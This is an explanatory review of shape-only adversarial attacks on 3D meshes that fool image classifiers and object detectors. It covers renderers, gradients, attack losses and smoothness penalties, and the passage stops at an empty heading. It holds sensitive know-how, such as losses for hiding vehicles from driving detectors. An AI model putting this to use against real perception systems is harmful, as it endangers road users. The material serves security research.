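# Adversarial Changes to the Shape of 3D Meshes Against Image Classifiers and Object Detectors

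## Meshes, rendered images and the attack on shape

A shape-only attack on a vision system changes only the form of a 3D object. The attacker moves points on the surface of a computer model, usually by small amounts, until a neural network makes a mistake about pictures of that model. The colours, lighting and camera stay the same, and the attacker aims to keep the object recognisable to people. Two papers introduced the method in 2018. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, reshaped 3D models to fool image classifiers. A few months later, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, did the same to fool both classifiers and an object detector. The altered model is usually called an adversarial mesh, but the term also covers models whose colours the attacker has changed, so it is easy to overestimate the effect of shape.

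### From a mesh to an image

A mesh represents a surface as a set of flat triangles, called faces, whose corners are called vertices. Each vertex has three coordinates, and each face is stored as a list of its three vertices. The texture is the colour assigned to the surface. Graphics software often stores it as a flat image that wraps around the object, but Xiao and colleagues gave each face one colour.

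Every face also has a surface normal, an arrow that points straight out from it. The normal is the cross product of two of the triangle's edges, scaled to length one, so moving a single vertex generally tilts the normals of all the faces that meet there.

Rendering turns the mesh into an image. Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Rendering*, divide the work for each pixel into two steps. The program finds the triangle that covers the pixel, taking the one nearest the camera where several overlap, and then computes a colour from the triangle's material, its normal and the lights. For a matte surface, the formula in *MeshAdv* is short:

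shade = a + Σ c · max(d · n, 0)

Here a is the ambient light that reaches every face equally, n is the normal, and the sum runs over the lamps, each with a colour c and a direction d. The colour in the image is the face's own colour times the shade. This renderer leaves out shadows and light that bounces between surfaces.

An attacker can darken a face of the mesh by tilting it, without changing its paint. In a hypothetical scene with ambient light of 0.3 and one lamp of strength 0.7, a face whose normal points 60 degrees away from the lamp has a shade of 0.65. Tilting the face another 10 degrees away from the lamp lowers its shade to about 0.54, a drop of 17 percent. Moving vertices can also shift the object's outline, which changes which pixels the object covers.

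Because the image colour in this formula is a product, a darker paint and a steeper tilt can give exactly the same pixel. A shape-only attack may therefore work much as painted-on shading would when seen from one camera under one light. The two produce different images when the lamp moves, because this changes the real shading but not the paint, or when a new viewpoint shows the altered outline.

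### What the networks output

An image classifier takes a whole image and outputs a probability for each category on a fixed list. The category with the highest probability is the predicted label. The output does not include the object's location in the image. DenseNet and Inception-v3, the two classifiers in *MeshAdv*, were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some ImageNet categories are very similar (five are kinds of turtle), so a wrong label may name a similar object or a completely unrelated one.

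An object detector outputs a list of boxes. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) describes how the widely used YOLO family does this. The network divides the image into a grid and predicts several boxes for each cell, each with coordinates and a confidence score, along with class probabilities. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the final score of a box as the probability that it holds an object, times how well the box fits the object, times the probability of the class if an object is there. A clean-up step then removes overlapping duplicates, although newer detectors such as the one analysed in *YOLO26* (2026) output unique boxes directly. An attacker who wants an object to vanish can lower any of these three factors, but has to do so for every box that would otherwise mark the object, since one remaining box is enough for a detection. For this reason,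 the US standards agency NIST (2025) rates detectors as harder to evade than classifiers in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

NIST defines an adversarial example as an input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. In the classic case, the attacker adjusts each pixel of a photograph separately, adding noise too faint for people to notice. This requires access to the image between the camera and the network, which Xiao and colleagues point out can be prevented by securing the camera. An attacker who alters the object instead doesn't need that access, because the camera records the alteration.

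### The attacker's problem

*MeshAdv* writes the image as

I = R(S; P, L)

where R is the renderer, S the 3D object, P the camera and L the lighting. P holds the camera's distance from the object and three angles. S bundles together the vertices, the faces and the texture. In a shape-only attack just the vertex positions may change: the triangles keep the same corners and the same colours, and P and L are whatever the scene dictates. The attacker looks for a new object S′ such that the network g, given the image R(S′; P, L), no longer outputs the right answer. The vector from a vertex's old position to its new one is its displacement, and the full set of displacements is the attack.

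An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must meet a stricter criterion, because the model has to give one label chosen in advance. If the target label for an aeroplane is "bicycle", for example, the attack fails when the model labels it "boat". Studies summarise both kinds of attack with an attack success rate, the share of tests in which the attacker reaches the goal. Untargeted and targeted rates are not comparable, and either is hard to interpret without knowing what the tests were.

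Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A common black-box method is transfer, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate, a different model whose inner workings the attacker can see, and then tries it on the victim model.

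An attacker who alters a mesh has to deal with a renderer as well as a network, and may know one without the other. Xiao and colleagues describe a black-box attack on a photorealistic renderer whose camera and lighting settings were unknown. "Black-box" refers only to the renderer here. The attacker still had full knowledge of the classifier or detector behind it, so the result doesn't show that the attack works against an unknown network. With a real camera, physical image formation replaces the renderer R, and nobody knows its exact settings.

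### From painted objects to moved vertices

Attacks on shape grew out of attacks on surface colour. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) printed a 3D turtle, leaving its shape unchanged but optimizing its colours over many random viewpoints and lighting conditions. A classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, came closer to changing shape by altering lighting, material and the normal map, a flat image that stores the direction of the surface at each pixel. They kept the camera fixed, and the altered normals did not have to match any possible surface. Liu and colleagues then moved the vertices themselves, as did Xiao and colleagues. Both used a differentiable renderer, a program that draws the image and also calculates how the pixels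 change as each vertex moves, so the network's error can be used to choose how to move the vertices.

*MeshAdv* attacks shape, even though painted patterns work well, because many objects have hardly any pattern on them. A printed patch on a plain white surface stands out to people, and perhaps to a defence that looks for it, and it leaves the object's 3D features intact for a defender to use. The paper therefore uses models of uniform colour, such as aeroplanes and bicycles, which remain easy to recognise from their form. The argument that shape changes are less noticeable seems sound for plain objects, but it is weaker for a car already covered in lettering. It also leaves aside effort, since changing a shape usually means making a new object, whereas anyone can apply a sticker.

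### Two difficulties

Xiao and colleagues name two obstacles that attacks on pixels do not face. One is that the attacker cannot set pixels independently, because shape, texture and light combine to produce each pixel and a single vertex affects all the visible faces around it. Liu and colleagues subdivided their meshes until each had more than 10,000 vertices, to gain more freedom. A mesh of 10,000 vertices has 30,000 adjustable numbers, many of them on the far side of the object where they have little or no effect on the image, whereas a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the standard input size for Inception-v3, has about 268,000.

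To measure this disadvantage, Zeng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on renders of objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. They limited how much any pixel could change to make the comparison with ordinary pixel attacks fair.

| What the attacker could change | Success on AlexNet | Success on ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 99.6% |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% |
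| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |

The attacks on normals succeeded almost as often as the pixel attacks but needed nearly twice the average change to the image. Even this result probably overstates how well attacks on shape work, because a normal map has its own entry for every pixel and so keeps much of the freedom of a pixel attack, whereas the normals of a mesh have to fit together as one connected surface. Zeng and colleagues also searched for physical changes that would reproduce a successful pixel attack, and found this almost impossible.

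The other obstacle is that people perceive objects in roughly three dimensions, so a change that is barely visible in one image may be obvious on the object. If the attacker pulls a vertex straight towards the camera, its position in the image hardly changes and only the shading around it shifts, but a spike is now visible from the side. Small pixel differences are therefore weak evidence that a shape is still plausible, and a mesh attack needs limits on the geometry.

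### A small literature

Most researchers have altered an object's texture rather than its shape. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 28 works published up to 2024 and related to attacks through differentiable rendering, 24 of which were attacks. It counts 15 works that altered texture, 7 that altered geometry, 5 that altered the object's pose, 2 that altered lighting and 1 that altered the sensor, with some works counted in more than one category.

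Of the seven, one attacks LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Another adds rain and snow to video to disturb estimates of motion, and a third derives its shapes from a neural radiance field, a learned representation of a scene. Two more build textured meshes against systems that combine cameras with LiDAR. Only Liu and colleagues and *MeshAdv* simply move a mesh's vertices to attack a network that receives only images. There are probably others, since the survey excludes attacks that don't use differentiable rendering, but the evidence on shape alone comes from few studies. The balance between shape and texture attacks does not appear to have shifted much since the survey. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) still describes optimizing a texture on a fixed mesh as a common strategy for changing an object's whole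 appearance.

### Mislabelled, missed, or hiding something else

An altered mesh can cause three failures, which studies do not always distinguish. The simplest is a wrong label, as when a classifier mistakes an aeroplane for a bicycle, or a detector draws the right box around an object but labels it wrongly.

A detector can also miss an object altogether, drawing no acceptable box around it. The number of misses depends partly on how detections are scored. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) explains that the standard measure of detector accuracy counts a detection as correct only if the class is right and the box overlaps the true one by more than a set threshold, typically half of their combined area. A car labelled as a truck therefore counts as an undetected car. For a vehicle deciding whether to brake, mislabelling the car is a much milder error than missing it, but a fall in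 average accuracy doesn't show which error occurred.

The third possibility is that the mesh makes the detector miss some other object. Xiao and colleagues put a reshaped model of a rabbit on a desk to hide the desk, and inserted altered meshes into a street photograph to hide a dog or a bicycle. They call this a disappearance attack, the same term that applies when an object hides itself. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to driving scenes, with a mesh beside a parked or moving vehicle that causes detectors to miss or misplace the vehicle. The method optimizes the mesh's appearance as well as its shape, so the attack's success cannot be attributed to shape alone. Any attack of this sort also needs a control, because an object placed in front of a car may hide it just by blocking the view. Xiao and colleagues provided one for the street photograph by also inserting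 the unaltered mesh.

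## How a recognition loss moves a vertex

Whichever failure the attacker wants, the method is the same loop. One pass goes like this:

1. The renderer draws the mesh as it currently stands.
2. The classifier or detector processes the image and outputs probabilities or boxes.
3. A formula called the loss turns that output into one number, which falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal.
4. The computer works backwards from the loss to find how fast it would change if each vertex moved along each axis. These rates make up the gradient.
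5. Every vertex moves a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

The loop then repeats with the moved vertices. The backward calculation is backpropagation, which engineers also use to train neural networks. Here the network stays fixed and the mesh changes instead. Liu and colleagues usually needed fewer than ten passes, or a few seconds of computing. Xiao and colleagues ran 5,000 for each attack, in five rounds of 1,000, because they were also searching for a good balance between fooling the network and keeping the surface smooth.

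### What the attacker minimizes

For a targeted attack on a classifier, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which in its simplest form is

L = −log p

where p is the probability that the network gives to the target label. At a probability of 1 percent the loss is about 4.6, at 50 percent it is about 0.7, and at full certainty it is zero. Minimizing it therefore makes the network more confident in the wrong answer.

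Xiao and colleagues print a longer version:

y′ log g(I) + (1 − y′) log(1 − g(I))

Here g(I) is the network's list of probabilities for the image I, and y′ is a list with a 1 for the target label and 0 for every other label. The second half of the formula is meant to lower the probabilities of those other labels. But the printed formula is missing a minus sign in front. The paper adds the formula to a smoothness penalty that should be small, so the attack has to minimize the sum. Minimizing the formula as printed would push the target label's probability towards zero. The paper's targeted attacks nearly always succeeded, so the code presumably had the right sign.

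The loss used by Liu and colleagues subtracts the cross-entropy of the correct label, so minimizing it lowers the network's confidence in that label, and adds the cross-entropy of a label the attacker wants the network to predict. Without the second term, the attack is untargeted.

Hiding an object from a detector takes a different loss, because the attack has to suppress every box marking the object. Against the detector YOLOv3, Xiao and colleagues minimize the highest probability that any box assigns to the label they want to hide. Once that probability is below the detector's cut-off, all the others are too. The drawback is that the gradient comes from one box at a time. If three boxes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the cut-off is 0.5, only the 0.9 box affects the gradient until its score falls to that of the 0.7 box. As printed, the loss also takes the maximum over the whole image, so minimizing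 it would hide every chair in a room. To hide just one, the attacker presumably has to restrict the maximum to boxes near that chair.

The alternative is to push down all the relevant boxes together. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, did this to hide a car by placing a mesh on its roof. Their loss includes every proposed box that overlaps the car's true box and has a score above 0.1:

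L = Σ −IoU · log(1 − score)

IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 adds about 1.8 to the loss, while one with the same score and an IoU of 0.3 adds about 0.7, so the attack concentrates on the boxes that fit the car best. Another term in the loss raises the scores of boxes where there is no object, to create phantom detections. Tu and colleagues attacked a detector that combines a camera with LiDAR, and they optimized the mesh's colours along with its shape. The loss would work just as well for a shape-only attack on a camera, but their results don't isolate the effect of shape.

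### From pixels back to a corner

The gradient goes back through the stages of rendering in reverse order. For the effect of shape on shading, the chain rule of calculus gives it as a product of three factors, which Liu and colleagues use in their update:

∂L/∂V = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂N · ∂N/∂V

V stands for the vertex positions, N for the face normals, I for the image and L for the loss. The factor ∂L/∂I is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. It comes from the network, and ordinary pixel attacks use it too. The shading formula gives ∂I/∂N, and the geometry of the triangles gives ∂N/∂V.

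Writing these factors out in full for an image with 268,000 colour values and a mesh with 30,000 coordinates would take a table of about eight billion rates, nearly all of them zero. Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020), in *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering*, point out that a program never has to build such a table. It starts with the loss gradient at the pixels and multiplies it back through the stages one at a time.

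The geometric factor follows from a short argument. Take a triangle with unit normal n, hold two of its corners still, and let h be the vector that runs from the edge between them to the third corner, at right angles to that edge. Sliding the third corner around within the plane of the triangle stretches or shrinks the triangle but doesn't tilt it. Raising the corner by a small distance ε along n swings the triangle around the opposite edge, like a lid on a hinge. The height vector becomes h + εn, and the new normal has to be perpendicular to it, which means that n changes by −εh/‖h‖². The derivative of the normal with respect to the corner v is therefore

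∂n/∂v = −h nᵀ / ‖h‖²

The product h nᵀ is a 3 × 3 matrix. It picks out the part of a displacement that lies along n and returns a vector along h.

Liu and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, although they too define h as running from the edge to the corner. A plus sign would be correct only if h ran the other way. The missing sign also looks like a printing error, because without it each step would raise the loss, and their attacks worked.

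Combining this derivative with the matte shading formula, for a grey image and a single lamp, gives one face's contribution to the gradient at its corner:

∂L/∂v = −G t c (d · h) nᵀ / ‖h‖²

G is the sum of ∂L/∂I over the pixels that the face covers, t is the face's own colour, and c and d are the strength and direction of the lamp. The gradient at a vertex is the sum of the contributions from all the faces that meet there. The shading of a face can push its corners only along the face's normal. A lamp whose direction is at right angles to h has no effect, because the tilt then turns the face neither towards the lamp nor away from it. Faces turned away from the lamp contribute nothing, and neither do pixels at maximum brightness, since the renderer in *MeshAdv* caps colours there. Liu and colleagues describe their lighting as a smooth function over all directions rather than as a few lamps,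 so more of the visible surface can contribute.

### Why small triangles help

The formula includes the triangle's height because the same movement tilts a short triangle much more than a tall one. If the attacker moves a corner by 0.1 mm along the normal, a triangle 10 mm high tilts by about 0.57 degrees and a triangle 1 mm high tilts by about 5.7 degrees.

If a lamp lights both triangles from 45 degrees with no ambient light, tilting them straight towards it makes the large one about 1 percent brighter and the small one about 9 percent brighter, according to the matte shading formula. Tilting them straight away makes the large one about 1 percent darker and the small one about 10 percent darker. Ambient light would reduce these percentages because it doesn't depend on the tilt.

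This is another good reason to subdivide a mesh before attacking it, besides the extra freedom that Liu and colleagues wanted. Xiao and colleagues also made their triangles denser. Moving a single vertex changes the total light in the image less in a fine mesh than in a coarse one, because a triangle with a tenth of the height and the same proportions covers only a hundredth of the area. The gain comes from moving many vertices at once, since a hundred small triangles fill the space of one large triangle and can tilt in different directions.

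A triangle's normal changes only when its corners move by different amounts, so an attack through shading tends to roughen the surface. Attackers add smoothness terms to the loss to counter this.

### Outlines and hidden surfaces

Shading is the easy part of the gradient. When a vertex moves, it also shifts its triangles across the screen and changes their distance from the camera. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, a paper by a different group from the one behind the first mesh attack, write the whole effect as a sum:

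∂I/∂V = ∂I/∂N · ∂N/∂V + ∂I/∂U · ∂U/∂V + ∂I/∂Z · ∂Z/∂V

U is the position on the screen and Z is the depth. An ordinary renderer has no usable value for ∂I/∂U or ∂I/∂Z, because it gives each pixel the colour of the nearest triangle that covers the pixel's centre.

When the outline of a rendered object moves outwards by a tenth of a pixel, the next pixel keeps its colour unless the outline reaches that pixel's centre. If it does, and the object has a brightness of 0.2 against a sky of 0.8, the pixel's brightness drops by 0.6 all at once. The same jumps occur inside the outline wherever one part of the object slides in front of another. As Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017) describe in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, the derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so no error signal gets back to the vertex. In a real camera, each pixel collects light over its whole area, so moving the outline by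 a tenth of a pixel would darken a pixel on the outline by 0.06.

Taking more samples within each pixel smooths the image but doesn't correct the gradient. Li, Aittala and colleagues explain in *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling* that the missing part of the derivative lies exactly on the edges of triangles, where a randomly placed sample has zero probability of landing.

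#### Leaving visibility out

Liu and colleagues ignore changes in visibility, arguing that these don't matter for infinitely small movements. This leaves only the shading term, which they can calculate exactly and efficiently. Their renderer handled more than 100,000 variables, while OpenDR, an older differentiable renderer, ran out of memory above 3,500.

The weakness is that real steps are not infinitely small. The outline shifts as the attack proceeds, and each new render includes the shift, but the gradient does not account for it. In practice the attack optimizes shading, and any change in the outline is a side effect. A shape-only attack of this kind therefore works mostly through light and dark patches on the surface, and it would have no gradient under purely ambient light.

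Zhang, Roussel and Jakob (2023), in *Projective Sampling for Differentiable Rendering of Geometry*, warn that ignoring visibility changes biases gradients so badly that even basic optimization tasks fail. The early attack still succeeded, probably because an attacker can use any change that lowers the loss, whereas recovering a particular shape from an image requires the outline to end up in the right place.

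#### A substitute gradient

Neural Mesh Renderer, the program that Xiao and colleagues used, draws the same sharp image as an ordinary renderer but substitutes an invented gradient during backpropagation. For a pixel just outside a triangle, it calculates how far the vertex would have to move sideways for the triangle's edge to reach the pixel's centre, and how much the pixel's colour would then change. It divides the colour change by the distance, as if the colour changed steadily rather than all at once. If a pixel would brighten by 0.6 after the vertex moved three pixels, the gradient is 0.2 per pixel.

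Kato and colleagues set the gradient to zero when moving the vertex would change the pixel in the wrong direction, for example by brightening it when a darker pixel would reduce the loss. For a pixel inside the triangle, they add up the effects of moving the vertex left and right. They repeat the whole calculation for vertical movement. The gradient is also zero if another surface hides the point where the edge would meet the pixel. In their survey of the field, Kato and colleagues add that only pixels within the horizontal and vertical extent of the object contribute to the gradient.

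This gives the attacker some control over outlines, but Laine and colleagues object to it because the slope isn't that of the image the network receives. Li and colleagues demonstrated one resulting error using a flat surface lit by a nearby lamp. Sliding the surface sideways under the lamp should change the image only at the borders, but Neural Mesh Renderer also computed changes around the bright spot in the middle. The error probably matters less for *MeshAdv*, which uses distant lamps that light a face equally wherever it is.

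The substitute gradient may still affect where the attack moves vertices. Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements in sharply curved regions near the camera, such as edges, and attributed this to the strong effect that moving vertices has on normals there. That fits the shading formula, but the substitute gradient is also largest where colours change abruptly, which often happens in the same places, so either cause could produce this pattern.

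#### Blurred edges

SoftRas, the renderer from *Soft Rasterizer*, changes the image itself so that it has a true gradient. Each triangle covers a pixel with a probability

D = sigmoid(± d²/σ)

where d is the distance from the pixel to the nearest edge of the triangle, the sign is plus inside and minus outside, and σ sets the amount of blur. The sigmoid is a smooth curve from 0 to 1, so the probability is one half on the edge itself. The renderer then mixes the colours of all the triangles, giving more weight to nearer ones, with a second setting γ that controls how strongly depth counts. As a result, even hidden triangles can receive a gradient, and a vertex can receive one for its depth.

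Distant and hidden vertices have gradients in principle, but substantial gradients need more blur than the default settings give. With the default σ of 0.0001, a pixel 0.01 screen units outside a triangle has a coverage probability of 0.27, but at 0.03 units the probability is about 0.0001. With the default γ, also 0.0001, a triangle that is only 0.001 further away on the normalized depth scale gets about 22,000 times less weight. In a test that turned a coloured cube to match a picture, starting with more blur and gradually sharpening the image reduced SoftRas's average error from 83 to 64 degrees. Neural Mesh Renderer had an error of 81 degrees with a comparable schedule, and random guessing gave 126.

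Blur makes solid surfaces partly transparent near their edges, and Laine and colleagues call the image incorrect for this reason. Tu and colleagues nevertheless chose SoftRas for their attack because its gradients can reach hidden and distant vertices. An attacker who uses SoftRas should also test the finished mesh in a sharp image, since part of the effect could depend on the blur.

#### Calculating the edges properly

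Later renderers are designed to calculate the derivative at the edges correctly without distorting the picture. The edge-sampling method that Li and colleagues published in November 2018 uses ordinary samples for the smooth shading and additional samples on the triangle edges to measure the difference in colour between the two sides. At a hidden edge, the colour is the same on both sides, so the sample correctly adds nothing. The method also covers shadows and reflected light, which the renderers in the first mesh attacks leave out. Its gradients agreed to within 1 percent with those from finite differences, a slow check that moves the object slightly and renders it again.

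The method was slow, taking seconds to minutes for a small image. Li and colleagues included an attack on a stop sign, which the VGG16 classifier labelled as a handrail after five steps. The attack changed 2,256 parameters, including the camera, the sunlight, and the sign's position and vertices, so the effect of shape alone is hard to judge from this example. Li and colleagues don't present the attack as robust.

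nvdiffrast, the renderer that Laine and colleagues built at the chip maker NVIDIA, is much faster. It draws a sharp image, finds neighbouring pixels that show different triangles, and checks whether an outline passes between their centres. If so, it blends the two colours according to where the outline crosses, which makes the pixels change smoothly as the vertices move. The blend is exact only for long vertical and horizontal edges. *Dressi* (2022), which presents a competing renderer, notes that this approach keeps the original appearance but passes outline gradients only to nearby vertices.

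On a very finely divided mesh, the triangles along the outline may be too small to cover the centre of any pixel, and the renderer then misses the edge. An attacker who subdivides the mesh to strengthen the shading may therefore lose some of the gradient at the outline. The loss seems tolerable, at least for simple shapes. Laine and colleagues recovered the shape and colours of a cube from images of 4 by 4 pixels, where the average triangle covered about half a pixel. They excluded about a quarter of the runs at that resolution because the meshes ended up tangled. The method failed at 2 by 2 pixels.

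Mitsuba, a photorealistic renderer that Xiao and colleagues had to treat as non-differentiable, now calculates gradients too. According to *Projective sampling integrators*, a tutorial for the current version, it makes separate estimates for smooth shading, for edges directly visible to the camera, and for edges that affect the image through shadows or reflections. The last kind is hard to sample. In the tutorial's example, which covers only the shadows of a bent wire, a plain estimate was far from the correct gradient, while a guided one came close with a fraction of the samples that finite differences needed. An attack could now use the shadows that an altered object casts. Better gradients only help the attacker find a suitable shape, though, and don't make the victim model more vulnerable.

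### Taking the step

With the gradient in hand, the simplest update is gradient descent, which Liu and colleagues use:

V ← V − γ ∂L/∂V

In this formula, γ is the step size, not the depth setting in SoftRas. The same step size applies to every vertex, but a vertex in the middle of a brightly lit face may have a gradient thousands of times larger than one near the edge of the visible surface. A step size that suits one is then far too large or too small for the other.

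Xiao and colleagues use Adam, a standard optimizer for training neural networks. It keeps a running average of each coordinate's recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Coordinates with consistently small gradients then move about as far as those with large ones, and erratic gradients partly cancel out. In a mesh attack, Adam also moves vertices that barely affect the image farther, which adds distortion for little gain unless a smoothness term limits their movement. Tu and colleagues also use Adam, with a step size of 0.001 for the vertices and 0.004 for the colours.

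Neither method keeps the mesh within fixed limits. Projected gradient descent does so by moving any vertex outside the permitted region to the nearest permitted point after each update. Tu and colleagues confine their rooftop object to a box that extends 0.8 metres from the centre along each horizontal axis and 0.5 metres up and down. If an update puts a vertex at 0.83 metres along a horizontal axis, the projection returns it to 0.8, and the next update starts from there.

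## Penalties and limits that keep the altered shape plausible

A box stops an object from growing too large, but the surface inside it can still become tangled. The recognition loss depends only on the network's output, so it doesn't require a vertex to move with its neighbours. If one vertex moves far out while those around it stay in place, it forms a spike. If a vertex crosses the opposite edge of its triangle, the triangle flips over and lies on top of the next one. On a thin part such as a wing, the upper surface can pass through the lower one, so that the mesh intersects itself.

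The clearest examples come from attacks on networks that classify point clouds (sets of points sampled from a surface) rather than images. *Generating Band-Limited Adversarial Surfaces Using Neural Networks* (2021) added a smoothing term because some of its attacks displaced single vertices. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) found spurs and self-intersecting surfaces in the output of Mesh Attack, the method from *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (2021). Self-intersection can make an object impossible to 3D-print. Mesh Attack already had three penalties on the shape, so penalties don't help much if they are too weak or measure the wrong thing.

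Xiao and colleagues warn that moving vertices may cause unwanted changes in a mesh's topology. Strictly speaking it can't, because topology is the way the triangles connect, and the attack leaves that alone. They probably mean folds and intersections. Their remedy, like most, is to minimize a sum:

L = L_adv + λ L_shape

L_adv is the recognition loss, L_shape is a penalty that grows as the shape becomes less plausible, and the weight λ sets the balance between them.

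### Smoothing the displacement or smoothing the shape

*MeshAdv* uses a displacement smoothness penalty:

L_shape = Σᵢ Σ_q ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖²

Δvᵢ is the displacement of vertex i, and q runs over the vertices that share an edge with vertex i. The double sum includes each edge once from each end, so it counts every difference twice. The following example uses a chain of three vertices, A, B and C, that all move in the same direction.

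| Displacements of A, B and C (mm) | Squared difference, A–B | Squared difference, B–C | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Moving the whole chain costs nothing, a spike in the middle is expensive, and a gradual slope is fairly cheap.

The penalty favours moving vertices in groups. In a flat sheet of equilateral triangles, where each vertex has six neighbours, raising a single vertex by 1 mm adds 12 to the penalty. Raising a six-sided pyramid that is 1 mm high and ten triangles in radius also adds 12, even though it moves 271 vertices, because the displacement differs by only 0.1 mm across each of the 600 affected edges. This fits Xiao and colleagues' plot of the displacements on an aeroplane's tail fin, where adjacent vertices tended to move in similar directions.

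The penalty stays at zero if the whole object slides sideways, however far it goes. Xiao and colleagues also use this formula to report how large their shape changes are, so those figures leave out any such shift. The penalty doesn't depend on the original surface either, so a ripple is penalized equally on a smooth fuselage, where it would stand out, and on a cluttered engine, where it might not.

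A shape smoothness penalty looks at where the vertices end up instead of how they moved:

L_shape = Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − mᵢ‖²

Here mᵢ is the average position of the neighbours of vertex i. Tu and colleagues used this penalty for their rooftop object. It also appears in an earlier attack on LiDAR alone, *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020). Both papers call it a Laplacian loss. Xiao and colleagues use the same name for their own penalty, but the two penalties behave very differently on an object with sharp edges.

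Suppose B is the top of a ridge, 10 mm above the midpoint between its neighbours A and C. Counting only the term for B, the shape smoothness penalty is 100 before the attack begins, and flattening the ridge by 5 mm reduces it to 25. The displacement smoothness penalty rises from 0 to 100 for the same movement. The first formula therefore encourages the attacker to flatten sharp edges that belong to the object, while the second discourages this.

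The shape smoothness penalty would tend to round off the edges of an aeroplane's wings. Such rounding did little harm in the two rooftop attacks, which started from a 162-vertex sphere with no sharp edges to preserve. The penalty also favours smaller objects, because halving every length cuts it to a quarter.

### Edge lengths

Spikes and badly stretched triangles have long edges, which an edge-length penalty discourages:

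L_shape = Σ (ℓ − ℓ₀)²

The sum runs over all edges, where ℓ is the length of an edge and ℓ₀ is a target length. In the flat sheet of triangles, raising a vertex by the length of one edge makes its six edges about 41 percent longer. With a target of zero, a common choice, this doubles their contribution to the penalty.

A target of zero also pulls the whole mesh inwards. Shrinking an object by 10 percent reduces this penalty by 19 percent without making the shape any more plausible, so another term has to hold the size. *Generating Band-Limited Adversarial Surfaces Using Neural Networks* avoids the problem by comparing each edge with its original length:

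L_shape = (1/E) Σ |ℓ′/ℓ − 1|

E is the number of edges, and ℓ and ℓ′ are the lengths before and after the attack. A 10 mm edge adds the same penalty whether it stretches to 12 mm or shrinks to 8 mm. But the shape can change even if every edge keeps its length. If the attacker pushes the tip of a shallow pyramid through its base, so that the bump becomes a pit of equal depth, no edge length changes and the penalty is zero.

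When Miao and colleagues lowered the weight of the shape smoothness penalty, the surface became locally uneven and intersected itself slightly. Lowering the weight of the edge-length penalty caused large areas of self-intersection. Both penalties are meant to prevent self-intersection, although neither formula measures it directly.

### Distance from the original

The Chamfer distance measures how far the altered surface is from the original. To compute it, a program averages the distance from each vertex in the altered mesh to the nearest vertex in the original, does the same in the other direction, and adds the two averages. Some versions square the distances first.

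Averaging the nearest-point distances can hide a spike. If one vertex out of 10,000 moves outwards by 10 mm, it adds only about 0.001 mm to the average for the altered mesh. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) also uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest of the nearest-point distances and would be 10 mm here. This measure detects the spike, but it doesn't detect slight roughness across the whole surface.

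According to *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019), an advantage of the Chamfer distance is that it stays small when points slide across the surface, whereas a direct limit on displacement counts this as a change. This tolerance makes sense for a mesh of uniform colour, because sliding a vertex within a flat area doesn't alter the picture. However, the Chamfer distance doesn't measure changes to the triangles. If two vertices swap places, the distance is zero because the set of positions is the same, but the faces attached to them are now tangled.

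An altered shape can have a good Chamfer distance and still look implausible. In tests by Miao and colleagues against the network PointNet++, an older method called the KNN attack had an average Chamfer distance of 0.0027, better than the 0.0040 of their own method. But the KNN attack covered the objects in dense, irregular bumps, and its error in surface curvature was about 30 times as large.

#### Hard limits on movement

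Another approach is to cap how far each vertex can move. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues set the limit at 0.002 along each axis, in the model's units, which allows a diagonal movement of about 0.0035. The cap limits the depth of a change, but the surface can still become rough. On a triangle 0.02 units high, raising one corner by 0.002 and lowering the opposite edge by the same amount tilts the face by about 11 degrees. Smaller triangles would tilt further with the same movements.

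A cap also has to be small compared with the object. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* describes an attack that uses the tanh function to keep each displacement between −1 and 1. Since the point clouds fit in a sphere of radius 1, a point can move almost as far as the object's radius along each axis, so the attack relies on the Chamfer distance to keep changes small. In their LiDAR study, Tu and colleagues capped displacements at 3 cm when making adversarial versions of a couch, a canoe and other things people carry on car roofs. A point-cloud classifier still recognised the objects, and the researchers judged them unambiguous to a human, though a 3 cm lump on a couch 1.7 metres long could be easy to see.

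A bounding box is looser because it limits only an object's outer size. In the LiDAR study, the sphere could extend up to 0.7 metres from the centre along each horizontal axis and 0.5 metres vertically, slightly less than the later rooftop attack allowed. Such a box suits an object that doesn't have to look like anything in particular, but it would do little to keep an aeroplane recognisable.

### Movement along the surface normal

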